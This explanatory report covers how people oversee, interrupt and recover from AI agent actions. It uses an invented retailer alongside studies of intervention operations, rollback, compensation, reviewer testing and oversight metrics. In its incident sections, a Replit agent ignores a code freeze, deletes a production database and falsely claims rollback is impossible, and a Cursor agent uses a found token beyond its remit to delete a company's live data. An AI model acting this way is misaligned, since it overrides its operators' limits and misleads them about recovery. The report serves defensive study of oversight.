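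People seem to interrupt Claude mostly to steer its work. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent harm, although a correction may sometimes do so. The percentages are approximate because Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

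Interrupting in time is also difficult. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone who checks the screen every few minutes will find many turns already over. The longest turns leave more time to interrupt, but following them takes more patience. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic also found that on complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure. But if Yue's instruction had dropped out of the conversation, as she believes, the agent would have had no reason to ask.

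### Six ways to intervene

Approval screens usually offer only "allow" and "deny". Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a larger set of operations. One part of the system, the reasoning plane, decides what should happen to an agent's action. Four other planes carry out the decision by controlling the network, the agent's identity and permissions, the computer it runs on, and the data it can reach. The system can intervene at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the final record.

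| Operation | What it does | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the run until a condition is met or an optional timeout ends | Hold a refund while the software rechecks the agent's permissions |
| Escalate | Sends the decision to someone with more authority | Ask a manager about an exception to the returns policy |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer powers | Allow only refunds up to $50 for the rest of the run |
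| Modify | Changes the action before it takes effect | Reduce a $90 refund to $45 |
| Defer | Lets the action proceed only if a condition holds by a deadline | Pay once the warehouse has scanned the return, and reconsider after 14 days |
| Rollback | Returns the run to an earlier state and tries to offset completed effects | Go back to the point before a wrong refund and ask for the money back |

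The "narrow" option is probably the most useful addition to an ordinary approval screen. A clerk who suspects that the agent has misread the policy could lower its limit without stopping other refunds. Tallam's design also gives every power an agent passes to a sub-agent an expiry time that the sub-agent can't extend, so a sub-agent that nobody managed to stop would eventually lose its access.

The set handles refusals less well, because Tallam treats "deny" as a pause that never ends. A paused agent can't try something safer, as it could if it received a refusal with a reason. Timeouts also need care. Tallam's pause ends when its timeout expires, so if a company used it to wait for a clerk who didn't answer in time, the action would proceed unless a later check stopped it.

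Tallam argues that the six operations cover every intervention an agent system needs, but doesn't offer a formal proof. A prototype of the decision-making part took only a few millionths of a second per decision. Tallam hasn't yet tested the full system on a live agent, and the prototype's speed doesn't indicate how long a clerk would take to choose among six operations instead of two.

Rollback is the most demanding of the six because it needs a checkpoint from just before the action and a way to compensate for each effect outside the system. If nobody can compensate for an effect, Tallam would let an agent cause it only when a policy explicitly authorises it.

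## How is the damage repaired when review fails?

When a harmful action gets past review, the company has to find the damage, prevent more and repair what it can. This goes faster if the company has decided in advance who does what and in which order.

### The order of recovery

Suppose a clerk at the invented retailer notices that the agent has been refunding whole orders when only one item arrived broken. The table shows one reasonable sequence of steps.

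| Step | Owner | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Whoever notices, with a named person to report to | A clerk sees a $90 refund for one $45 kettle |
| Stop | The clerk on duty | The clerk presses the stop button |
| Withdraw access | On-call engineer | The engineer cancels the agent's payment and email passwords |
| Establish what it did | Engineer and finance clerk | They list every refund since the mistake began |
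| Restore or compensate | Finance manager for money, warehouse manager for stock | They correct the records and ask for money back |
| Tell those affected | Customer service manager | Customers learn what went wrong and what they need to do |
| Find the cause | An engineer who didn't set up the agent | The engineer finds that the agent misread the returns policy |
| Decide whether to restart | The manager accountable for the agent | The manager restarts it after a test on the same cases |

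Withdrawing an agent's access is a separate step from stopping it, because its passwords still work and another session could use them. It should also come before any repair. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab says that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it.

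The retailer should establish what the agent did from records that the agent can't write, such as the payment system's own list of refunds. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) builds this principle into TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary apps. Even if the agent reports that a task is done, TaskVM closes it only after a separate program has checked fresh screenshots for the intended change and for changes to anything the user wanted left alone.

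The order of repairs can change. If the agent has recorded kettles that don't exist, customers may be buying them, so the warehouse manager should correct the stock record before anyone finishes the list of refunds. The company should also warn people early if they can limit their own losses, even if it can't yet explain what happened.

### Why restoring a checkpoint is not enough

Restoring an agent's checkpoint changes only what the checkpoint contains, usually the agent's conversation and some files. Yang and colleagues write that "a checkpoint is not time travel". Restoring one does not unsend an email to a customer, reverse a payment, or recover a record deleted from a supplier's system.

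Restoring an earlier state can also cause new damage. If the retailer returns its agent to a point just before a refund, the agent's record shows an unanswered request, although the money has gone. The agent may then pay again, and a check for repeated call IDs won't catch the second payment because it has a new ID.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks. They warn that a restored agent can also reuse an authorisation it has already used up. The remedy is to log the agent's effects on outside systems and leave that log unchanged when restoring the agent. When the agent repeats a logged action, the software returns the recorded result instead of running the action again.

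A restored database has the same problem on a larger scale. If the retailer goes back to last night's copy of its orders, today's refunds disappear from its records but not from customers' accounts. Up to 1,000 customers would appear to be still waiting for refunds. Somebody has to compare the restored database with the payment system before the agent restarts.

Restoring a saved copy can also erase good work done since the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit four test files, then made a legitimate change to a different paragraph of each. Restoring the saved copies erased the later change in all four. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge made no change and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

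Researchers have paid little attention to repairing damage. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 offer any form of rollback. Some of these 27 restore only the agent's memory or undo a half-finished task. Ding and colleagues say that reversing an outside effect, such as a payment, is rarer still, but they give no separate count. Their collection doesn't cover the whole field, and it covers research more than commercial products.

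### Compensation for a wrong refund

When nobody can undo an action by restoring an earlier state, software can use a saga, a technique from database theory. The software logs each action with a counter-action, and after a failure it runs the counter-actions in reverse order. This sequence matters when later actions depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a replacement order and then books a courier for it, the software should cancel the courier first, while the order still exists.

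In one example, a customer bought two kettles at $45 each and one arrived cracked. The agent refunded $90, added two returned kettles to the stock record, and emailed the customer to confirm a full refund. The customer was owed only $45 and had returned neither kettle.

| Order of repair | What the agent did | Counter-action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emailed a confirmation of $90 | Send a correction | The customer has already read the first email |
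| 2 | Added two kettles to stock | Subtract two kettles | Someone may have ordered a kettle that wasn't there |
| 3 | Paid $90 to the customer's card | Ask for $45 back | The customer may refuse |

The stock correction shows why the log needs to record the change as well as the old value. Suppose the record showed 10 kettles, the agent wrongly raised it to 12, and customers then bought 3, leaving 9 on record. Subtracting the 2 that the agent added gives the correct count of 7. Restoring the old value would give 10, which is 3 more than the warehouse has.

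Strict reverse order isn't ideal here because the correction email would go out before the finance manager had decided whether to ask for the $45 or write it off. The three repairs don't depend on each other, so a person could fix the stock first, settle what to do about the money, and then send one accurate email. Reverse order is a sensible default for software that has no record of which actions depend on which.

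### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, automate this process. Their software sits between an agent and its tools, so developers can add it without rewriting the agent. It works as follows:

1. It logs each tool call as pending before the call runs, and afterwards marks it as completed or failed.
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, it tries again, with pauses between attempts.
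3. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
4. If that fails too, it uses the log to work out the order of the completed calls, and reverses it.
5. For each call, it finds a counter-action and takes the inputs from the log, such as the booking number needed to cancel a flight.
6. It runs the counter-actions. If one fails, it stops and reports the error to the user.
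7. It adds a summary to the agent's context, so that the agent continues from what actually happened.

Developers can list the counter-actions in the agent's settings or in the description of each tool. If they don't, a language model chooses them, as it did in most of the experiments.

On a customer service benchmark, an ordinary agent succeeded in 82% of airline tasks, 90% of retail tasks and 45% of telecom tasks. With RAC, it succeeded in 97%, 100% and 99%. Handing the task to a person without leaving side effects also counted as success. SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the whole job and its compensation in advance, did about as well as RAC.

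The gap was larger on three new tasks with failures that the instructions hadn't mentioned. Each task was run three times, and RAC succeeded in eight of the nine runs and SagaLLM in four. An ordinary agent succeeded in three with added instructions on how to recover, and in none without them. In the hardest task, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none with the stronger GPT-5.4. These samples are tiny, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it.

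RAC's riskiest feature is that it assumes a tool has no side effects if it finds no counter-action for it. Perera and colleagues chose this because RAC would otherwise raise an error for harmless actions that nobody needs to undo, such as printing text on a screen. But sending an email does have side effects, and it can't be undone. Unless someone has listed a correction as the email's counter-action, RAC could reverse the stock change, skip the email and report a complete rollback.

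RAC also reacts mainly to errors, and a wrong refund usually produces none because the payment system did what the agent requested. Developers can have a model check for mistakes in meaning, but it may well miss a mistake that a reviewer missed. The current version of RAC always rolls back everything. If the retailer's agent was refunding 60 customers for a lost lorry and the last refund failed, RAC would try to reverse the 59 correct ones.

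### Declaring in advance what can be undone

In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi proposed that every tool come with a declaration of how reversible its effects are. Their scheme has five classes, and software can use a tool's class to decide whether the agent must ask before using it. The examples here come from the invented retailer.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
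| R0 | Changes nothing | Look up an order | Act |
| R1 | Can be restored exactly | Change a stock figure that nobody outside has seen | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Can be compensated at a known, limited cost | Book a courier with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover, for example because it takes another person's help | Pay a refund that only the customer can return | Ask each time |
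| R4 | Irreversible | Send a customer's address to a stranger | Never act without authorisation |

The class depends on the worst effect a call could have, though special rules can lower it for safer inputs. An unclassified tool counts as R4 unless it comes with trusted information that supports a lower class. This default is safer than RAC's opposite assumption, but it produces more prompts.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 existing tools. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. Many tools carry simpler labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these can't mark an effect as compensable. For 61 of the 481 tools they could compare, whether an agent would have to ask depended on which labels were used.

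The declarations may be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 rated the action as harder to undo than the draft had. One tool that saves changes to a software project was labelled R1, but its documented undo procedure lost the record of an unfinished merge. A company should therefore test a tool's undo procedure before relying on the tool's label.

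Such declarations may not reduce the number of prompts. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, their system would have paused 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before any change. Their system caught all 29 actions linked to attacks, while the simple rule caught 18, but the 11 extra catches all depended on treating visits to web pages as possible leaks.

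### UndoBench and the danger of trying again

An agent can't always determine whether its action worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) lists five points at which a failure can interrupt an action and tests three of them. Its percentages come from four workflows run with two commercial models, and count only trials in which the agent could complete the same task when no failure interrupted it.

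| Point of failure | Example | Recovered by trying again | Recovered by checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The refund request never reaches the payment system | 77% | 77% |
| During the change | The money moves, but the order record isn't updated | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | The refund is complete, but the reply gets lost | 43% | 75% |
| After confirmation, before the agent saves it | The server crashes before it records the reply | Not tested | Not tested |
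| During compensation | The stock correction fails halfway | Not tested | Not tested |

The full benchmark has 36 workflows in eight areas, including payments, databases and messaging. Each trial runs a workflow twice under the same conditions, except that one run includes a failure. This separates agents that can't do a task from those that can do it but can't recover from the failure.

The main study used 12 of the workflows and tested what happened when a change went through but the agent never received the reply. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an outside effect, such as a charge, in 53% of trials. The newer commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did no better. Together they recovered in 21.5% of trials by trying again,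 and duplicated an effect in 58%.

The best remedy was in the services that receive the agent's requests. Attaching the same ID to every attempt helps only if the receiving service checks for repeats, and only three of the 12 workflows used services that did. When Sah and colleagues made all the services check, the commercial models recovered in 97% of trials and duplicated nothing. The retailer should therefore find out whether its payment provider rejects repeated IDs, since a better model won't make up for a missing check.

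UndoBench mostly measures whether an agent can finish an interrupted job without making things worse, and it hardly tests undoing. Sah and colleagues left out checkpoints because they couldn't save the state of a remote payment or cloud service, and left out compensation because the tools had no registered counter-actions. The environments were also simulations with one failure at a time, while real accidents can involve several.

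### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 executive records and a similar number of company profiles.

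When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's public quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer about rollback or not known the options. In either case, a company that believed the agent might have given up data it could still recover. At least one person should know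 how to restore the data without asking the agent, and should have practised doing it.

The agent could do this much damage because Lemkin's app used a single database for both development and live data. After the deletion, Replit began giving each app two databases, one for development and one for live data, and restricted the agent to the development one by default.

The recovery procedure has changed too. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now restores the database only if the user selects an extra option, and that option covers only the development database. Restoring live data takes a separate procedure. Clicking "rollback", as Lemkin did to get the data back, would not recover a live database today, so a company has to repeat its restoration test whenever its platform changes.

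### The PocketOS deletion

Nine months later, on 24 April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It found an access token (a password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database.

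Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. He writes that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but that its website didn't make the choice clear.

The two accounts differ on the backups. Railway kept a volume's backups in the same volume, and Crane wrote that the deletion had destroyed them too, leaving nothing newer than a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, but it eventually recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports.

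By then PocketOS had restored the three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. The retailer would face the same kind of mismatch if it restored last night's copy of its orders.

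With one token, the agent deleted the live data and put every recent backup out of PocketOS's reach, so the company could restore only a three-month-old copy on its own. Only Railway could use the offsite disaster backups, and customers can't count on it doing so. *Postgress volume lost* (2026) describes a customer who lost a volume through the same command 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee told the customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS deletion, docrocket-mad asked Railway's forum for help with another lost database in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. When first told that Railway could do nothing for customers without their own backups, docrocket-mad cited the disaster backups and asked for a second look.

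Railway's dashboard had long allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used did not. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface, though it still doesn't cover every way to lose the same data. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported having replaced a volume in May and was told that the 48 hours apply to a deleted volume but not to one that the user has wiped.

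A backup is useful to the retailer if it is recent, the agent's passwords can't be used to delete it, and somebody has successfully restored it. At 1,000 refunds a day, restoring a nightly backup could lose the records of up to 1,000 refunds, and restoring a three-month-old one could lose about 90,000.

### Can undo replace approval?

Abdelwahab argues that every action on Railway should be reversible, and sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". If undo is reliable, asking people to approve each action seems to add little, especially since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A 48-hour delay on destructive actions still protects someone who clicked "allow" without reading.

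Undo repairs more harm than approval prevents if *d* × *r* is greater than *c*, where *d* is the share of harmful actions that someone notices in time, *r* is the share of their harm that the company can then repair, and *c* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches. Suppose people notice 90% of wrongly deleted databases within 48 hours, and the company can repair 95% of the harm from those deletions. Undo then repairs about 86% of the total harm, far more than a reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrongful deletions would prevent.

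Overpaid refunds are different because few customers complain about receiving too much money. If the retailer notices 10% of the overpayments and recovers 80% of that money, undo repairs only 8% of the harm, which is less than even a poor reviewer would prevent. Undo works best for damage that people are likely to notice, and it still depends on human attention after the agent has acted.

**Leaked data** is the clearest case of damage that can't be undone. If an agent sends a password to a stranger, the company can change it, but if the agent sends a medical file, the company can only ask the recipient to delete it. The company can't prove that no copy exists or make the recipient forget what they read.

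Restoring all the data may not undo the harm to third parties. PocketOS got all its data back, but the rental businesses had already spent a Saturday without their bookings. These businesses had no say in how PocketOS stored its passwords or backups. Railway's 48-hour delay would have protected them better than any later repair.

Damage found late is harder to undo because the time limit for undoing it may have passed and people have already acted on the mistake. If a clerk discovers after a month that the agent entered wrong prices, restoring the old price list would erase a month of legitimate changes, and customers have already paid the wrong amounts. If mistakes can be undone only within 48 hours, a month-end review comes too late for nearly all of that month's mistakes.

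Better undo tools may also make people less careful. Yang and colleagues had 37 people compare TaskVM, which labels actions by how far they can be undone, with an ordinary chat interface. Participants felt more able to recover from mistakes with TaskVM and trusted the agent more, although the researchers kept the agent's results the same in both. If feeling safer makes people check less often, they will notice fewer mistakes in time to undo them.

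The retailer could still drop approval for many actions. Its agent could correct stock figures freely, as long as someone compares them with the shelves before the log of changes expires. Refunds could wait in a queue until the end of the day, which makes them easy to cancel, but a clerk would still need to check the large ones because overpaid customers rarely call to report the mistake. An email that would send one customer's order history to another should wait for approval, because restoring a backup can't unsend it.

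## How can a review boundary be written down and tested?

The invented retailer can fit its whole review boundary on one page. The version below uses figures from the earlier examples: 1,000 proposed refunds a day, 2% of them wrong, reviews that cost $2 each, and clerks who catch 60% of the wrong refunds they see.

### The refund agent's boundary

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| The agent does alone | Looks up orders. Makes refunds up to $167, which the software pays at 5 pm |
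| The software holds for a clerk | Refunds above $167, and any refund that takes a customer's weekly total above $167 (about 80 a day together). Emails to an address that isn't on the order |
| The software blocks | Changes to bank details, deletion of orders, and more than one refund a minute |
| Who reviews | The refund clerk on duty, up to 150 refunds a day. Deputy: the second refund clerk. The shop manager decides exceptions to the returns policy. Deputy: the finance manager. Nobody reviews a refund they asked for |
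| What they may do | Approve, refuse, reduce the amount, or stop the agent |
| What they see | The customer's request, the exact amount and card, the effect, who is affected, the deadline for cancelling, the evidence for and against, and what follows a refusal. The agent's explanation comes last, with a label |
| If nobody answers | The deputy gets the request at noon the next day. After two days it lapses, and the customer receives a message with the name of someone to contact. Approvals expire after 24 hours |
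| Stop control | A button on every clerk's and manager's computer and phone cancels the agent's access to the payment system |
| Repair | The on-call engineer withdraws the agent's passwords and lists what it did. The finance manager corrects payments, the warehouse manager corrects stock, and the customer service manager informs customers |
| Accepted loss | About $930 a day in wrong refunds, before repair |
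| Owner | The operations manager, who also decides whether the agent restarts |

The same page lists the results that would force a change:

| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| Clerks catch fewer than 30 of 60 planted errors | The owner cuts the limit per clerk from 150 to 75 or revises the prompt, then repeats the test |
| Clerks catch fewer than 20 of 60 | The agent may no longer propose refunds above $167, and staff handle those claims themselves |
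| Clerks refuse more than 3% of good refunds | The owner clarifies the returns policy and revises the evidence in the prompt |
| At least nine of 200 sampled small refunds are wrong | The threshold falls from $167 to $74 |
| A drill fails, or the stop button takes over a minute to work | The agent stays off until a repeat succeeds |

The accepted loss comes mostly from small refunds. The 80 large refunds contain about $480 of errors a day, of which clerks stop $288. The 920 small ones contain another $736 of errors a day, and reviewing them all would cost $1,840. Leaving the small refunds unreviewed is sensible, but a named person should approve the loss.

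A clerk can check a random sample of 50 small refunds a week. Over four weeks, the retailer would expect four errors in 200 refunds, and would see nine or more by chance only about 2% of the time. Nine errors in 200 is a rate of 4.5%, and at that rate the formula gives $74 instead of $167.

The retailer should set these limits before running any tests, because a manager who has already seen the results can find a reason to accept almost any of them.

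### Testing the software first

A clerk's refusal to approve a payment is useful only if it stops the payment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practitioner's book, describes an approval queue that scripts could bypass without waiting for a person because some components were missing. In another of the author's systems, a check meant to block code changes stopped working when a program it needed wasn't installed.

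The book recommends following a proposed action through to its effect and deliberately causing the failures the safeguard is supposed to handle. At the retailer, an engineer could refuse a test refund, change the amount after approval, let a request expire, and disconnect the approval service. Each time, the engineer would check the payment system, not the approval screen, to see whether money had moved. These tests need a separate copy of the system, since a failure on the live one would pay out real money.

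Reid and colleagues propose similar tests for systems of several agents. Engineers introduce faults where agents hand over work, such as a sub-agent that doesn't respond or two tools that return contradictory results. They then measure whether the system stops the fault from spreading, makes it worse or recovers. For agents that control robots or laboratory equipment, Zhu and Cai would start with simulations, then run trials with harmless materials, then supervise real procedures with stop conditions set in advance. They would next introduce deliberate faults, and only after that let an agent run unattended for longer.

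### Planted errors

Once refusals work, the retailer can plant wrong refunds and measure how many its clerks catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, using software that projects stored X-ray images of weapons onto images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites both as precedents for testing the people who review AI agents. The paper found that AI companies have had their automated monitors tested with planted failures, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Anthropic's planted-command experiment tested people who answer permission prompts, which is a different job.

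A planted refund must do no harm if a clerk approves it. The retailer can give it an ID that the payment system is set to block, and check that the block works before planting the first one. The same ID should keep the refund out of the stock record and sales figures, and prevent any email to the customer. A manager also needs a way to recognise a planted refund, so that they don't phone the customer about it if a clerk passes it on.

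A planted test case also has to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners at this airport normally caught 88% of projected threats, but part of that success may come from recognising fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, because about two thirds of the images looked realistic.

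The retailer can avoid most of this problem by copying real refunds and changing one detail. For example, it could take a real order for two kettles, one of which arrived cracked, and propose refunding both. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying near misses and past cases. For past cases, people with plenty of time first work out the right answer, and the company compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

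**The planted errors should vary**, because people learn what to look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar ones. When the researchers planted extra targets and gave feedback after each, students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. But when students searched for two different letters, the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers had planted it. If the retailer plants only refunds that are too large, its clerks may get better at checking amounts but no better at noticing that goods never came back.

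Missing information may be especially hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together they found 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. People may well have the same weakness, so some planted refunds should lack a delivery record or a return scan.

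Planting too many errors distorts the test result. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people miss more targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. Adding one planted refund a day to the 80 that clerks review raises the share of bad refunds from 2% to about 3%, but adding ten would raise it to 13%. Clerks would then probably catch a larger share than they normally do. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real performance anyway, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. If planted errors make clerks more alert, the retailer has a reason to keep planting them after the test, because the catch rate may fall when it stops.

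### How much 60 planted errors can show

Even if the clerks catch all 60 planted errors, they may have been lucky and still miss some errors in general. If they miss a share *m* of such errors, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they catch all 60 is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. With *m* at 5%, this is 4.6%, so the retailer can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 5%. When clerks miss none, dividing three by the number of planted errors gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

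| Planted errors, all caught | True miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the clerks miss three of the 60, the limit rises to about 12%. They will probably miss many more, judging by the evidence from permission prompts. If they catch 36 of 60, their true catch rate is probably between 47% and 72%.

Because of this uncertainty, the boundary requires a change if clerks catch fewer than 30 of 60, rather than fewer than 36. Clerks with a true catch rate of 60% would fall below 30 less than 5% of the time. At a true catch rate of one third, reviewing the large refunds only breaks even, saving the $160 a day that it costs. Clerks with that rate would reach 30 less than 1% of the time.

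The calculation also assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Planting the same mistake 60 times is closer to running one test than 60, and planted errors can't cover a mistake that nobody has thought of.

### Treating clerks fairly

One clerk's results are much less certain than the team's. A clerk with a true catch rate of 60% who meets ten planted errors will catch four or fewer about one time in six. A manager who disciplined every clerk who caught fewer than half would often be punishing them for bad luck or for a workload the manager had set.

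Under EU rules, airport screeners who fall below a minimum score take extra training and must pass a test before they return to screening. The retailer could do something similar. It should tell clerks beforehand that it plants errors, why it does so and what it records, but not when the errors will appear. After each planted refund, it should immediately tell the clerk that it was a test and what was wrong with it. The retailer should first use the team's results to improve the prompt or lighten the workload. A clerk who keeps missing errors after that gets training and another test.

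*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code from AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% approved more and 35% approved less. The paper suggests rotating reviewers, showing them how their own approval rate changes alongside later defects, and checking long runs of approvals. A long run is a good reason to recheck some of the approved work, but it isn't evidence that the reviewer was careless. For example, if 2% of refunds are wrong, a clerk who makes no mistakes still has a 36% chance of approving all of the next 50.

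### The measures and what they can hide

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of wrong refunds put before clerks that they refuse or correct | Wrong refunds that never reached a clerk |
| False alarm rate | Share of good refunds that clerks refuse | How much each refusal costs the customer |
| Decision time | Time from opening a request to answering it | Whether the clerk was reading |
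| Queue age | How long the oldest request has waited | Clerks who keep the queue short by clicking faster |
| Override rate | Share of requests that clerks refuse or change | Whether they were right to do so |
| Time to stop | Time from the first harmful action to the last | Slow detection, if staff know that a drill is coming |
| Share of harm repaired | Harm that the company reverses or offsets, divided by all the harm | Harm that nobody has discovered |

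On an average day, only 1.6 of the retailer's 20 wrong refunds are large enough to reach a clerk. Clerks catch 60% of the wrong refunds they see, so review stops about one of the 20, or 24% of the loss by value. Pistillo and colleagues propose a measure that would include the errors that never reach a reviewer. A company plants errors across all of its agents' activity and counts those that get past both the automated monitors and the people.

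Measuring the override rate requires counting corrections separately from approvals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting it. The approval rate is 100%, although the agent would get every query wrong if it worked alone. The retailer's approval rate would be misleading in the same way if a clerk reduced a refund from $90 to $45 and the retailer recorded it as a simple approval.

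A reviewer can decide quickly because the prompt is clear or because they are careless. The trial by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed that faster answers are not necessarily more accurate. Confidence is no better a guide, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) offers a reason. People overseeing a coding agent felt sure after generic checks that couldn't have revealed the hidden defects. The paper also points to a measure of review workload, the share of work that people have to review for a system to reach a given reliability. Two systems with almost equal accuracy needed review of 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same target.

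Time to stop is a more useful measure when a company divides it into stages. Pistillo and colleagues separate the time from the agent's action to a warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from that review to a remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to end the run. More reviewers would hardly have helped, because most of the delay came after the review began. Review is the slow stage in another case they consider, where a large incident produces 5,000 warnings and staff can review only 50 a week, so the backlog would last almost two years.

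The share of harm repaired is probably the easiest figure to inflate. In the earlier example, the retailer repaired 8% of the harm from overpayments, but a report that counted only the overpayments the retailer had discovered would show 80%.

Two of the 2026 proposals go beyond these seven measures. Reid and colleagues would ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened in finished jobs, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. The company would then measure how accurate the reconstructions are, how long they take and how confident the reviewers feel. Zhu and Cai want reports on agents to identify the exact model and the software around it. They also want separate counts of the tasks the agent attempted, those it technically completed, those it completed within the rules, and those whose result somebody outside the system verified. A refund to the wrong customer's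 card is technically complete, so it might count as a success in a report that gives only one success rate.

### Replaying a failed run

The seven measures don't show whether an intervention actually helped. A clerk might refuse a wrong refund only for the agent to make the same mistake in its next attempt. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure the effect of an intervention directly. Their test environment simulates the back office of an online retailer, where agents refund customers, cancel orders, correct stock and send email. The method has four steps:

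1. Take a recorded run in which the agent failed, and restore the environment to the moment just before one of its actions.
2. Replace that action with a different one and let the same agent continue alone. Do this five times.
3. Restore the same moment, rerun the agent's original action and let it continue. Do this five times too.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

The third step is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help. When Canale and Soulis reran the original action at randomly chosen points, the agents then succeeded 27.7% of the time.

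In one failed run, the agent made a mistake in a required email to a customer about compensation. Nine of the 13 models that examined the run rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five with the original refund. Counting interventions would not reveal that this one did harm.

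The 13 models examined 62 failures, knowing that each run had failed. The best raised the success rate by 51.3 points, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. In a second test, five models supervised 87 runs step by step. These were the same 62 failures and 25 runs that were heading for success. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it. The supervisor could intervene only once per run and didn't know how the run would end. Canale and Soulis deducted five points for every intervention, so a needless one lowered the supervisor's score.

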